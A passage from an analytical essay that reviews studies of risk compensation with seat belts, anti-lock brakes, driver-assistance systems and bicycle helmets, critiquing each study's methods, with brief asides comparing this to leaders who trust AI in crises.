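Cohen and Einav collected those figures for the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, with gaps in the early years. Most came from state surveys in which observers stood at junctions and counted belted people in the front seats. The researchers then compared belt use with deaths per mile travelled, allowing for factors such as income, unemployment, speed limits and drinking laws.

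They ran the comparison in three ways. The table shows the change in deaths associated with a 10 per cent rise in belt use, for example from 50 to 55 per cent of people.

| Comparison | Occupant deaths | Non-occupant deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between states included | +1.1% | +1.5% |
| Each state compared with itself over time | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| As above, using only changes in belt use linked to the laws | −1.3% | −0.4% (not significant) |

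The non-occupant figure in the first row is weak evidence for risk compensation, because the same method implies that belts kill the people who wear them. A better explanation is that dangerous roads make people more likely to wear belts. A state with icy roads could then have many belted drivers and many deaths, even if no driver took more risks because of a belt. Cohen and Einav think this is probably why Garbacz and another economist, Risa, got results that seemed to support Peltzman.

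Comparing each state with itself removes the effect of fixed differences, such as mountains and long winters. But a state where deaths are rising might promote belts more heavily, which would still distort the comparison. Cohen and Einav therefore used the laws as an instrument, meaning a source of change in belt use that should have no other connection with deaths. This assumes that states did not pass the laws in response to rising deaths. A federal survey of how the laws came about supports that assumption, since it attributes their timing to politics, such as whether a governor had devoted the session to gun control or revenue. Cohen and Einav also checked whether earlier trends in deaths predicted when a state would pass a law, and found no significant evidence that they did.

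With the instrument, the estimated benefit to occupants became larger and the effect on non-occupants could no longer be distinguished from zero, though the margin of error for the last figure in the table runs from a fall of about 2.6 per cent to a rise of about 1.9 per cent. Even at the upper end, belts would save far more lives than were lost. The United States had roughly 35,000 occupant deaths and 5,000 non-occupant deaths a year in this period, so a 10 per cent rise in belt use would save some 440 people in cars and, at that upper end, lead to about 90 more deaths outside them.

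One result doesn't fit. When Cohen and Einav related deaths directly to the laws, using percentage changes, primary laws were associated with a rise of about 9 per cent in non-occupant deaths. They admit that this looks like a Peltzman effect and that they can't explain it, but they doubt it for two reasons. The rise disappeared when they measured deaths per mile instead of percentage changes, and it persisted when they added belt use to the equation, which should have accounted for at least some of the rise if belts had caused it. Their doubts are reasonable, but 9 per cent is also about what one would expect if drivers had given up much of their added safety.

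Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national seat belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the government's estimate of 5,536. They attribute the difference to the government's measure of belt use, which was based on drivers in fatal crashes instead of roadside surveys, and not to risk compensation. Careful drivers are also more likely to obey a new belt law, and they have fewer crashes in which a belt could save them, so a law can save fewer lives than crash tests suggest even if nobody drives differently.

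### Twenty-two more years of data

In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2022), Anderson, Liang and Sabia reproduced Cohen and Einav's main results and extended the data to 2019. The extra years matter because 21 states moved from secondary to primary enforcement during them. The longer period also matters for Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, under which a safety measure can work for a while before drivers adjust.

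Anderson and colleagues also used a newer statistical method, which compares states that have a given type of law with states that never adopted it. The older method can compare a state that has just passed a law with states that passed theirs years ago. Those earlier states make a poor baseline if the law's effect grows with time, because they are still changing.

Primary laws cut occupant deaths by 5 to 9 per cent. The estimates for secondary laws were smaller and depended on the method. Before states passed primary laws, their occupant deaths followed much the same trend as those elsewhere. Deaths then fell by about 5 per cent in the year the law took effect and were almost 9 per cent lower after four years or more. If drivers had gradually returned to a target level of risk, the reduction would have been large at first and then shrunk.

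Anderson and colleagues found no significant effect for non-occupants in their main models. Their central estimate for primary laws is a fall of about 4 per cent, but the published standard error implies a range from a fall of about 21 per cent to a rise of about 13 per cent. A complete offset would require a rise of roughly 13 per cent. When they coded the laws more simply, the upper limit fell to between zero and 7 per cent, which makes a complete offset look unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

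The result here also depends on whether changes are measured in deaths per mile or in percentages. In percentage terms, non-occupant deaths rose by about 10 per cent after primary laws in the original years, which was only just statistically significant. With the data to 2019, the estimated rise is about 8 per cent, slightly less precise and not statistically significant. It's hard to say which approach deserves more trust. The deaths-per-mile approach assumes that a law changes deaths per mile by the same amount in every state, while the percentage approach assumes that it changes them by the same percentage.

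Anderson and colleagues also tried weighting states by population, so that California counts for more than Wyoming. In three of four versions of this analysis, non-occupant deaths rose significantly after states upgraded from secondary to primary enforcement, which the researchers describe as consistent with risk compensation. Two of those three versions give the same estimate from the same years, a rise of about 14 per cent, but calculate the margin of error differently. That estimate relies heavily on California, which upgraded in 1993 and had more people than the other five jurisdictions that upgraded by 1997 combined.

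A rise of 14 per cent is also too large to fit easily with the change in occupant deaths. An upgrade raised belt use by about 13 points, from an average of 63 per cent. If belted drivers had begun to crash 14 per cent more often, occupant deaths should have risen by about 4 per cent despite the extra belts, but in the same model they fell by about 1 per cent. Perhaps drivers became careless in a way that endangered pedestrians far more than themselves, but some other change in California seems at least as likely an explanation. With the data to 2019, the estimated rise is about 3 per cent and not significant, although it is 9 per cent with the newer method.

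### Wearing a belt and passing a law

In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) argue that much of the research on car safety cannot answer the question. They divide the field into controlled tests, studies of police crash records, and studies of total deaths across populations. They think the first two have fatal flaws and the third can answer a limited range of questions.

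They object that crash tests fix in advance the things drivers choose for themselves, such as speed, route, weather and whether to wear a belt, and that crash records leave out people who avoid a crash. The chance of dying on a trip is the chance of a crash multiplied by the chance of dying in it. If a belt halves the chance of dying in a crash but its wearer becomes twice as likely to crash, the wearer is no safer, yet crash records would make the belt appear to halve deaths.

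Maheshri and Winston apply the same objection to a well-known method that Leonard Evans published in 1986. Evans looked at crashes in which one person in the car wore a belt and another didn't, and compared their chances of dying. He estimated that belts reduced deaths by 42 per cent. The method accounts for the severity of the crash, but it can't show whether wearing a belt made the crash more likely. It also covers only people who travel with someone whose belt habits differ from their own.

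They are right that neither method can measure risk compensation on its own, but they go too far in treating the results as almost useless for policy. Calculating an offset requires an estimate of the device's direct benefit, and the obvious sources are crash tests and comparisons between occupants of the same car. Total deaths then show how much of that benefit remained.

Their main numerical argument is weaker still. They say that differences in the studies' settings can't explain the gap between estimates of 40 to 60 per cent from crash tests and crash records and estimates of around 10 per cent or less from studies of total deaths. But the larger figures are for a person who puts on a belt, and most of the smaller ones are for a state that passes a belt law. Most people don't change their habits when a law passes, because some already wore belts and others ignore the law.

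The earlier calculation already allows for this. If a belt prevents 45 per cent of deaths, deaths should fall by about 11 per cent after a primary law and about 6 per cent after a secondary one. The measured falls are 5 to 9 per cent for primary laws, and about 4 per cent for secondary laws in Cohen and Einav's data. Primary laws therefore fall short of the expected benefit by between about a fifth and a little over half, far less than comparing 45 per cent with 10 per cent suggests.

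Risk compensation could explain that shortfall, but so could several other things. Careful people may have been the first to obey. States had a reason to overstate belt use because federal money depended on it. The surveys covered only front seats in daylight, while the death counts also include back seats and nights. If compensation explained the whole shortfall, non-occupant deaths should have risen by about 3 to 7 per cent, and most of the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a rise of that size.

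Maheshri and Winston also note that belt use rose from about 70 per cent in 2000 to 92 per cent in 2023, while road deaths fell by only about 2 per cent. They concede that this comparison doesn't control for other factors, but they find it hard to think of other changes that could have hidden much of the benefit of belts. Phone use while driving is an obvious possibility, as is any increase in the distance people drove.

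Maheshri and Winston are more convincing about the limits of aggregate data. Researchers need a law that took effect at different times in different places, and they can't tell from total deaths which drivers changed their behavior. But Maheshri and Winston slightly overstate these limits. Although they say the data may not exist for teenagers, Anderson and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Carpenter and Stehr that used the federal record of fatal crashes to show that both kinds of belt law reduced teenage deaths.

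### What pedestrian deaths can miss

Even with perfect data, the non-occupant test can miss risk compensation. A driver who goes faster on an empty rural motorway endangers himself, his passengers and people in other cars, but hardly any pedestrians. If belted drivers take their extra risks mostly on such roads, non-occupant deaths will barely change. Pedestrians may also respond to worse driving by taking more care or walking less. Cohen and Einav had no figures for how much people walked or cycled in each state, so they couldn't allow for this.

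Counting crashes would avoid some of these problems. Cohen and Einav did this for 17 states over six years and found no significant effect of belt use, but police reports miss many minor crashes. Crash counts are better in motor racing. The Fraser Institute chapter describes a 2010 study by Pope and Tollison of NASCAR, the American stock-car series. After NASCAR required drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint, serious injuries almost disappeared, but accidents per race increased. The non-occupant test would have missed this increase because there are no pedestrians on a racetrack. Professional racers have unusually strong reasons to use added protection to drive faster, so ordinary commuters may respond much less.

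Measuring deaths per mile doesn't capture compensation in the form of extra driving. If belts made people willing to take trips they would otherwise have avoided, but they drove each mile as carefully as before, total deaths could rise while deaths per mile stayed the same. The same omission would be serious when assessing heads of government, because a leader who trusted AI systems might handle each confrontation as carefully as before but enter more of them.

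The laws also changed the habits of people who had chosen not to wear a belt. Maheshri and Winston report that only 19 per cent of Americans wore one in 1985, that nearly two-thirds opposed compulsory belts in a 1984 Gallup poll, and that about a third still did not wear one in 1995. Someone who buckles up to avoid a fine may not feel much safer, and so may have little reason to drive faster. The lack of a clear rise in pedestrian deaths is therefore better evidence about reluctant users than about people who adopt a device because they believe in it. A leader who relies on AI to contain a crisis is more likely to belong to the second group.

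## How drivers behave with belts, anti-lock brakes and driver assistance

Pedestrian deaths are an indirect sign of how people drive, but several research teams have observed driving directly. One team did so in the Canadian province of Newfoundland when it made seat belts compulsory and belt use rose from 16 to 77 per cent. Belt use barely changed in Nova Scotia, which had no such law at the time, so the researchers could use that province as a control for anything else affecting how people in the region drove.

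Before and after Newfoundland's seat belt law, researchers measured speed, stopping for amber lights, left turns in front of oncoming traffic and how closely drivers followed the car ahead. The changes in Newfoundland were much like those in Nova Scotia, except that Newfoundland drivers slowed down on expressways, the opposite of what risk compensation predicts.

This is stronger evidence against compensation than it may seem, because so many drivers changed their habits. Most American drivers didn't change their belt use when belt laws passed, but about six in ten Newfoundland drivers started wearing one. If each of them had driven 5 kilometres an hour faster, the average speed would have risen by about 3 kilometres an hour, which a roadside survey has a fair chance of detecting. But the law may also have made drivers more wary of the police and led them to slow down, which could have hidden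 a small amount of compensation.

Janssen's 1994 experiment in the Netherlands had the opposite result. As Vrolix describes it, Janssen compared habitual belt wearers with habitual non-wearers on a 105-kilometre motorway route. The non-wearers drove faster when they had to wear a belt. In a follow-up study, people who had recently started wearing belts still drove faster and were more inclined to follow other cars closely.

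Reluctance can't explain why the two results differ, since most of the newly belted drivers in both places had been told to buckle up. But Janssen's drivers knew they were in an experiment, and a researcher's instruction to put on a belt draws attention to the belt, while Newfoundland's drivers were on ordinary trips. Newfoundland is therefore the better guide to how a law affects average driving, but the follow-up makes it hard to dismiss Janssen's result as a reaction to the first day of a test.

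Streff and Geller (1988) tried the same thing with go-carts. People who first drove without a belt, and then put one on, sped up significantly. A belt also holds the driver in place through bends, so some of the extra speed may have come from better control. People also have little reason to drive slowly on a go-cart track.

### What anti-lock brakes do

Brakes fit the example in Gibson and Crooks's footnote better than belts do, because they help to prevent the crash. In an emergency, most drivers brake so hard that the wheels lock. If the front wheels lock, the car slides straight ahead even if the driver steers, and if the rear wheels lock, it can spin. An anti-lock braking system (ABS) detects when a wheel is about to lock, then releases and reapplies its brake many times a second, so the driver can still steer while pressing hard on the pedal.

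ABS also shortens many stops, especially on wet roads. On loose gravel, however, it made stops 27 per cent longer on average in tests by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. Many drivers mistakenly think that the main purpose of ABS is to stop the car sooner. A driver who follows more closely because of this may lose more safety than the brakes provide.

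### Taxis in Munich and Oslo

The best-known study of ABS took place in a Munich taxi company in the 1980s. Some of its taxis had ABS and the rest were identical cars with ordinary brakes. Aschenbrenner and Biehl wanted to test Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, which implies that ABS cannot reduce accidents for long. According to their paper, *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, they assigned drivers to the two kinds of taxi at random. Random assignment is important because car buyers who pay extra for better brakes may be unusually careful, or may be planning to drive fast.

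Accounts of the experiment differ on whether the ABS taxis crashed slightly more than the others or equally often, because there were two sets of crash data. In the main data, from 1981 to 1983, the ABS taxis had a slightly higher accident rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Aschenbrenner and Biehl later analysed another year of the company's accidents, they found no difference in how often the taxis crashed or how badly, although Vrolix adds that the ABS taxis had more accidents on slippery roads, where ABS ought to help most.

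In 1985 and 1986, the researchers also measured how the drivers behaved. Drivers of ABS taxis went faster, took bends more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and drove with a shorter clear view ahead. They also got into more traffic conflicts, in which someone has to act quickly to avoid a collision. Sudden hard braking was more common in the ABS taxis, but this is weaker evidence of risk-taking because a driver with ABS can brake harder in the same emergency.

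Together, these observations are the strongest evidence in road safety that a device made drivers take more risk. They don't show that drivers gave up the whole benefit, because a single taxi company probably had too few crashes to reveal a small one. Later American data suggest that cars with ABS have about 6 per cent fewer crashes of all kinds, and detecting a reduction that small would have taken roughly 2,000 crashes in each group of taxis. Taxi drivers are also unusual because they drive all day, which teaches them what the brakes can do, and because a quicker trip leaves time for another fare.

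Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways the drivers compensated. One was inattentive driving by people who felt safer, which is closer to automation complacency than to risk compensation. Another was overestimating how safe the car was in certain conditions. The accident figures combine all six, so even a clear rise would not have shown how much came from deliberate risk-taking.

In *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis travelling between Oslo and its airport and gave the drivers questionnaires. Taxis with anti-lock brakes drove an average of 2.2 seconds behind the vehicle in front, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without them. At 80 kilometres an hour, those gaps are about 49 and 62 metres.

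Gibson and Crooks predicted this response, and it is large. However, unlike the Munich team, Sagberg and colleagues did not control who drove which taxi, so drivers who like to follow closely might have chosen cars with better brakes. The Oslo result would therefore be weak on its own, but it agrees with a randomised experiment in which ABS drivers also left themselves less room.

### Test tracks and ordinary roads

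In a Canadian experiment, Smiley and Rochford (1991) had 80 people drive on a closed track. Half drove with ABS after hearing about its benefits, and the other half drove with ordinary brakes. Half of each group also practised emergency stops. People who had practised with ABS drove faster, on both wet and dry roads. Those who had ABS but had not practised did not drive significantly faster than people with ordinary brakes. Feeling the system work seems to have affected speed, although Smiley and Rochford thought that knowing about ABS explained more of the change in behaviour than practice did.

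A test track is a poor place to measure how much risk people will accept. Maheshri and Winston argue that controlled settings remove the physical and financial dangers that restrain people on real roads. Someone who has just been shown how well a car stops may want to try the brakes on an empty track.

NHTSA therefore looked for the same effect on public roads. For *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) set up laser speed guns and video cameras on bridges near Ohio motorways. They measured the speed of vehicles driving away from the bridge, so that drivers wouldn't see the equipment and slow down. They then used the licence plates to find out which vehicles had ABS. The data covered 7,464 vehicles at four sites, all with a speed limit of 65 miles an hour.

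Vehicles with ABS averaged 69.9 miles an hour and those without averaged 69.5, a bigger gap than chance would normally produce in a sample this large. But newer cars also went faster, and they were presumably more likely to have ABS. When Mazzae and colleagues allowed for the age of the car, the site and whether the road was wet, ABS made no significant difference to speed. Among vehicles travelling at 66 miles an hour or more, the difference passes their test of significance, and it still does at 67, 68 and 69, although they claim to have found no effect when they looked only at vehicles above a given speed. They ran twenty overlapping tests of this kind, so a few positive results are weak evidence. Even if ABS caused the whole gap in average speed, a car would have only about 1 per cent more energy to lose when braking.

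The study is good evidence that ABS doesn't make ordinary drivers go noticeably faster on a motorway in daylight, but much weaker evidence about risk compensation in general, because Mazzae and colleagues measured only speed. The clearest effect in Oslo was on following distance. In Munich drivers also took bends more sharply, but three of the four Ohio sites were straight. The researchers acknowledge these limits and accept that a minority, such as habitual risk-takers or drunk drivers, might respond to ABS even if the average driver doesn't. Yet they conclude more broadly in their summary that adaptation to ABS "is not occurring" in real driving.

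The researchers also doubted that drivers were adapting to ABS because, in a national telephone survey for the same programme, 18 per cent of drivers didn't know whether their car had it, and many who had heard of it didn't know what it did. People would struggle to adapt to a system they don't know they have. But some owners overrated ABS, believing for instance that it let them follow other cars more closely, and an average across all drivers could easily miss a change in how these owners drove.

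NHTSA also staged an emergency. Volunteers who had been told the study was about normal driving followed another car for about fifteen minutes, until a Styrofoam car suddenly moved into their path. Drivers who knew they had ABS pressed the brake pedal no harder than other drivers. On dry pavement, 69 per cent of all participants braked too gently to trigger ABS or lock the wheels. Smiley and Rochford had seen ABS drivers brake harder on their track, but that finding may not apply to a real surprise. The NHTSA test provides little evidence about the higher speeds, because drivers choose their speed long before an emergency.

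NHTSA tracked other volunteers' everyday driving over a longer period and again found little sign that ABS made people drive more aggressively. Maheshri and Winston distrust such studies because people who know they are on camera may behave better and reckless drivers seldom volunteer. The Ohio study avoids both problems, so it is the more useful of the two, even though it measured only speed.

### The crash records

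By the mid-1990s, researchers had crash data on many cars with anti-lock brakes, and were puzzled to find that these cars hit other vehicles less often on wet roads but ran off the road more often. The results of an evaluation published in 2004 were typical, with 18 per cent fewer multi-vehicle crashes but 35 per cent more run-off-road crashes. Supporters of risk compensation argued that drivers ran off the road because they trusted their brakes and went into bends too fast.

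The most thorough official evaluation, *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009), used American data from 1995 to 2007. It also reviewed earlier work, including an NHTSA analysis of fatal crashes from 1989 to 1993 that illustrates the method. Vehicles from the last two model years without ABS had 431 fatal run-off-road crashes and 1,021 fatal multi-vehicle crashes on dry roads, a ratio of 0.42. Vehicles from the first two model years with ABS had 463 and 858, a ratio of 0.54, which is 28 per cent higher.

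Comparing ratios doesn't require knowing how far the cars travelled, but the ratio would stay the same if ABS made drivers bolder in a way that raised both kinds of crash equally. NHTSA partly checked for this by looking at which car had hit which in the dry-road crashes, and found little difference between cars with and without ABS.

The table gives the estimated effect of ABS on passenger cars in the two periods.

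| Type of crash | 1989–93 | 1995–2007, all roads | 1995–2007, wet, snowy or icy roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal, car ran off the road | +28% | +9% | +34% |
| Fatal, side of car hit a fixed object | +57% | +30% | +85% |
| Fatal, hit a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −27% | −13% | no change |
| Fatal, with another vehicle | −24% (wet roads) | −4% (not significant) | −12% |
| All fatal crashes | about 0 | −1% (not significant) | +1% (not significant) |
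| All crashes, fatal or not | – | −6% | −16% |

In the later period, ABS prevented a useful number of minor crashes but hardly any deaths overall. We cannot tell from the pedestrian figure whether drivers compensated, because better brakes, unlike belts, protect pedestrians directly.

The increase in run-off-road crashes has several possible causes besides risk compensation. When ABS activates, the pedal shakes and the system makes a noise, and some drivers took their foot off the brake in alarm. Others pumped the pedal as they had learned to do with ordinary brakes, but pumping keeps ABS from working properly. ABS also lets drivers steer while braking hard. A driver who slams on ordinary brakes and swerves slides straight ahead, but with ABS may steer off the road. Some models also gained more power or a sportier image around the time they got ABS, so they may have attracted different buyers.

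From 1995, NHTSA, carmakers and insurers ran a campaign with the slogan "Stomp, stay, and steer" to teach people how to use ABS. The later increase in fatal run-off-road crashes was 9 per cent instead of 28. It was similar in older and newer cars, which suggests that improvements in the hardware were not responsible for the change. Kahane and Dang think drivers' early ignorance of ABS may explain much of the difference. That is plausible, but the campaign also told people not to follow more closely or take bends faster because they had ABS. If the campaign worked, it could have reduced both misuse of the pedal and risk compensation, so we can't tell from the smaller increase which had been the bigger problem.

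Harless and Hoffer (2002) found that the early increase was almost entirely among drivers who had been drinking. From 1993 to 1995, drinking drivers in ABS cars were in 64 per cent more fatal crashes than expected from the record of the same models without ABS, while sober drivers were in 11 per cent fewer. By 1996 to 1998, the excess among drinking drivers had disappeared. Harless and Hoffer suggest that these drivers were especially unaware of how to use ABS and slowly learned. Another possibility is that better brakes led people who already took risks to take more. A daytime speed survey in Ohio would have missed both groups.

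The remaining 9 per cent looks more like a mechanical problem than a behavioural one. The increase was only 4 per cent on dry roads, which was not significant, but 34 per cent on wet, snowy or icy roads. If ABS had made people bolder in general, dry roads should have shown more of an effect. The largest increase was in cars that hit something side-on, usually after sliding sideways. Braking on a wet road uses up much of the tyres' grip, so even moderate steering can start a slide. ABS lets the driver keep steering but can't correct that slide.

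Electronic stability control (ESC) brakes individual wheels to stop a slide. An early NHTSA evaluation estimated that adding it to cars with ABS reduced fatal run-off-road crashes by 36 per cent. Drivers may have compensated for ESC too, but not by enough to cancel its benefit. Kahane and Dang say they still have no convincing explanation for the run-off-road crashes in cars with ABS.

The findings of Evans and Gerrish (1996) fit compensation better. They studied two-vehicle crashes in five American states in 1992 and 1993. On wet roads, ABS cars were 32 per cent less likely than other cars to run into the vehicle ahead. On dry roads, where ABS makes less difference to stopping, they were 23 per cent more likely to do so when both vehicles were moving. Drivers who follow too closely would produce this pattern, because the extra grip would protect them only in the wet. But the margin of error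 on the dry-road figure was 15 percentage points either way, and these were early ABS cars, whose buyers may have differed from other drivers. In the data to 2007, ABS cars caused 17 per cent fewer crashes with other vehicles on all roads combined.

### Airbags and motorcycles

Insurance records for airbags seemed at first to show strong compensation. Hoffer and Millner (1992) examined 21 car models that had gained a driver's airbag. Vrolix reports that, relative to other cars, injury claims rose for 16 of the models and claims for damage to the car rose for 18. An airbag shouldn't cause crashes, so the rise in damage claims suggested that drivers might be taking more risks. Peterson and colleagues (1995) then studied police records from Virginia and found that drivers of cars with airbags started an unusually large share of the fatal crashes they were in. They concluded that people drove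 these cars more aggressively.

People choose which car to buy, which makes the crash records of different cars hard to compare. Harless and Hoffer returned to the question in 2003 and attributed the bad record of cars with airbags to the kind of people who had bought them. They found no evidence that airbags changed how anyone drove. The Munich study avoided this selection problem through random assignment.

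Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) used data on individual drivers to account for who acquires airbags and ABS. They found that safety-conscious people were more likely to acquire the devices, which should make the devices look more effective than they are. Even so, the devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They inferred from this that drivers had traded the added safety for quicker trips. That may be right, but they did not measure trip times. For ABS, a benefit of about 6 per cent would be easy to miss without a very large sample.

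ABS has a much better record on motorcycles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reported in 2010 that motorcycles with ABS were 37 per cent less likely to be in a fatal crash than the same models without it. A rider who locks a wheel often falls off, so ABS has more to prevent on a motorcycle than in a car. Careful riders may have been more willing to pay for ABS, which would exaggerate the benefit. EU law has required ABS on motorcycles over 125 cubic centimetres since January 2017, according to *Motorrad Kurven-ABS*, a study of ABS for use in bends by Germany's Bundesanstalt für Straßen- und Verkehrswesen.

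Car drivers in Munich and motorcyclists could both be compensating for ABS, even though the results differ. If ABS prevents few crashes in a car but many on a motorcycle, the same small change in driving would cancel the benefit in the car but leave most of it on the motorcycle.

### Systems that warn, steer or brake

Anti-lock brakes act only after the driver has pressed the pedal, but newer driver-assistance systems act earlier. Some only warn the driver, for instance when the car drifts out of its lane. Others brake, steer or keep a set distance from the car in front by themselves. The systems that act by themselves are the closest civilian example of a machine that people trust to prevent an accident. Because they take over the task as well as making it safer, they make it harder to separate risk compensation from complacency.

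The largest study here concerns systems that warn drivers, without intervening, when they leave the lane without signalling, get too close to the car ahead or approach a pedestrian or cyclist. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) combined Israeli police and transport records for 2018, covering 2.6 million cars of 6,318 models and nearly 133,000 speeding tickets. Models with these systems received about 11 to 14 per cent more speeding tickets, after allowing for the type of car, the number on the road and the average distance they travelled.

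Vertlib and colleagues then asked whether this was true of all drivers, using parking tickets as a sign of willingness to break rules. Once they included tickets, the link between warning systems and speeding appeared only among models with parking tickets, and it grew with the number of tickets. They concluded that the systems made rule-breakers worse and had no visible effect on anyone else. This would fit the American data on drinking drivers, where a small group also seemed to account for the harm.

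That conclusion has serious problems. The researchers had data on car models, not drivers, and counted parking tickets per model. A popular model will collect more parking tickets than a rare one because there are more of them. At the average rate in the data, a model with about 3,400 cars on the road would receive 100 parking tickets a year without its owners behaving any worse than other drivers. Popularity could also explain the very close correlation between parking and speeding tickets, which Vertlib and colleagues take as support for their measure.

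The study's main equation adjusts for the number of cars of each model, but every additional thousand cars multiplies the expected number of tickets by about 1.5, whether the model has one thousand cars or twenty thousand. One would expect twice as many cars to receive roughly twice as many tickets. The study also lists no adjustment for the age of the car. Warning systems are more common in new cars, and in Ohio new cars went faster whatever brakes they had. The study is therefore weak evidence that anyone sped up because of a warning system.

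The other research that Vertlib and colleagues review is mixed, and they sometimes overstate what it shows. They report that Yu and colleagues (2021) found no sign that a collision-warning system changed how often people braked hard, but later cite the same paper as support for adaptive behaviour. Bao and colleagues (2020) studied teenage drivers on real roads and found that driver assistance did not reduce tailgating or speeding. This is not evidence of compensation, which would require drivers to take more risks with the system than without it.

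Some of the findings can be sorted by what the driver did. Naujoks and Totzke (2014) found that drivers went too fast when they had a system that warns of a traffic jam ahead. If they expected the system to warn them in time, this is risk compensation, because they chose the higher speed. McDonald and colleagues (2018) surveyed owners of cars with driver assistance and found that many knew little about what the systems could do and relied on them far too much. An owner who stops checking the blind spot because a warning light will come on has become complacent. Naujoks and colleagues (2016) found that false alarms made drivers less likely to heed later warnings. This is neither risk compensation nor complacency, because the drivers trust the system too little.

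Crash records rarely show whether a driver took a risk deliberately or was distracted. If a car with automatic braking runs into a lorry, for example, the driver may have been following too closely on purpose or looking at a phone.

A smaller benefit than expected doesn't prove risk compensation either. Yue and colleagues (2019) estimated that driver-assistance systems could be almost 50 per cent less effective in practice than under ideal conditions. But they considered the technology's limits and how many people buy it and switch it on, as well as how people behave with it. Turning off a warning removes its benefit without making the driver take more risks. Even after this reduction, they expected the systems to prevent between 13 and 30 per cent of crashes, depending on the type of road.

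The most recent crash evidence also points to a net benefit. Maheshri and Winston, who harshly criticize most research on car safety, consider their own 2025 study with Yu credible evidence that even low levels of automation can reduce accidents and deaths. If they are right, drivers have not offset all of the gains by taking more risks or paying less attention, though they may have offset some.

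Maheshri and Winston expect fully self-driving cars to remove most of the problem, because the person in the car would no longer control its speed or its distance from other cars. That person would still decide where and when to travel, and driver assistance may already affect this decision. Shichrur and colleagues (2021) found that older drivers spent many more hours on the road, and went further, after they had a collision-warning system. The extra driving may greatly improve life for someone who had given up driving at night, but it is also a way of taking more risk that measurements of speed and following distance would miss.

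## Experiments and field studies with helmets and protective gear

Protective gear is a good subject for experiments on risk compensation because researchers can give a volunteer a helmet and then take it away, which they can't easily do with a car's brakes. But researchers can't deliberately put volunteers in serious danger, so the most tightly controlled experiments usually involve the least risk, and studies of real danger usually lack random assignment.

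### A helmet for a computer game

The best-known experiment involved no physical danger. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, told 80 people at the University of Bath that a head-mounted device would track their eyes while they worked at a computer. Each person was randomly assigned to wear the device mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The device didn't track anyone's eyes, but the experimenter ran a fake calibration program to make the story convincing.

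The participants then played a gambling game. Each press of a button inflated a balloon on the screen and added to a sum of pretend money. The balloon could burst on any pump from the first to the 128th, wiping out that balloon's earnings, but players could stop and bank the money at any time before that. Over 30 balloons, people in helmets averaged 40.4 pumps on the balloons that didn't burst, compared with 31.1 for people in caps. The helmet group also scored 23.2 out of 40 on a questionnaire about sensation seeking, the appetite for thrills and new experiences, compared with 18.8 for the cap group.

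Peltzman's driver, who weighs possible gains against possible losses, would play this game the same way with or without a bicycle helmet, because he wouldn't expect it to protect him from losing pretend money. Gamble and Walker suggest priming as the explanation. In priming, a cue brings related ideas to mind and makes certain actions come more readily, without the person noticing. The helmet might bring to mind the idea of protection, which might then make a gamble more attractive.

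They present this as speculation, and some of their own results fit it poorly. The people in helmets were no less anxious than the people in caps. Helmet habits also made no difference, although one might expect the strongest response from cyclists who usually wear a helmet and associate it with safety. A sample of 80 people is too small to settle that point.

If priming is real, protective gear could encourage people to take risks it doesn't protect against. Gamble and Walker raise this possibility, but say that researchers would first have to repeat the result in real settings. If the effect holds, having a trusted AI system in the room could also make leaders bolder about matters the system doesn't cover.

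The game is a poor measure of recklessness, however, because the people in helmets played better by taking more risk. A player earns the most on average by aiming for 64 pumps, and both groups stopped well short of that. Someone who always planned to stop at 40 would earn about 17 per cent more than someone who always planned to stop at 31.

Radun and Lajunen, in *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*, object that the experimenters knew the purpose of the study and who was wearing what. The experimenters also spent time fitting the device to each person's head, and could have unintentionally conveyed what they expected. In some kinds of experiment, such expectations shift results by one standard deviation on average, which is more than either of the differences in Bath (0.59 and 0.73). Gamble and Walker also didn't report how they found their participants. If they recruited local students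 who had heard of the laboratory's helmet research, some may have guessed the study's purpose. Radun and Lajunen accept that nobody can now tell whether any of this happened.

They also find it odd that the headgear had a larger effect on the questionnaire, which measures a personality trait, than on a simple game. One possible reason is that the groups differed from the start. Participants filled in the questionnaire only after putting on the headgear, so there is no earlier score to compare. Random assignment makes a chance difference of this size unlikely, but if more thrill-seekers did land in the helmet group, that could explain both results.

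### The attempt to repeat it

Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019), in *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*, tried to repeat and extend the experiment in Germany with 40 people, half of them in helmets. Everyone wore a cap of electrodes to record brain activity, and the helmet group wore a shower cap and a bicycle helmet over it. The control group wore no hat, and the supposed eye tracker stood on the table in front of them.

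Schmidt and colleagues also used a different game, with real money. In each of 240 rounds, players chose between two gambles that both paid 5.5 cents on average. One always offered an even chance of 11 cents or nothing. The other ranged from nearly as risky (10 cents or 1) to almost risk-free (6 cents or 5).

The helmet group did not take more risk overall, and its sensation-seeking score was close to the control group's (22.5 against 22.1). But the control group chose the riskiest gamble less often when the alternative was safer, while the helmet group chose it about half the time whatever the alternative was. When the alternative was 6 cents or 5 cents, the helmet group chose the riskiest gamble 49 per cent of the time and the control group 26 per cent.

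Schmidt and colleagues interpret this as indifference to risk, caused by weaker mental control. But people also choose half the time regardless when they have stopped paying attention and press buttons at random, and an hour or more under three layers of headgear might have that effect. Schmidt and colleagues argue against this explanation by noting that the helmet group rated the safest gamble less favourably than the control group did, so they seem to have had a preference. However, that was the only significant difference among 18 such ratings, and chance alone would produce about one. The brain recordings did show that a rhythm researchers associate with mental control was weaker in the helmet group, but its strength had no relation to how often people gambled.

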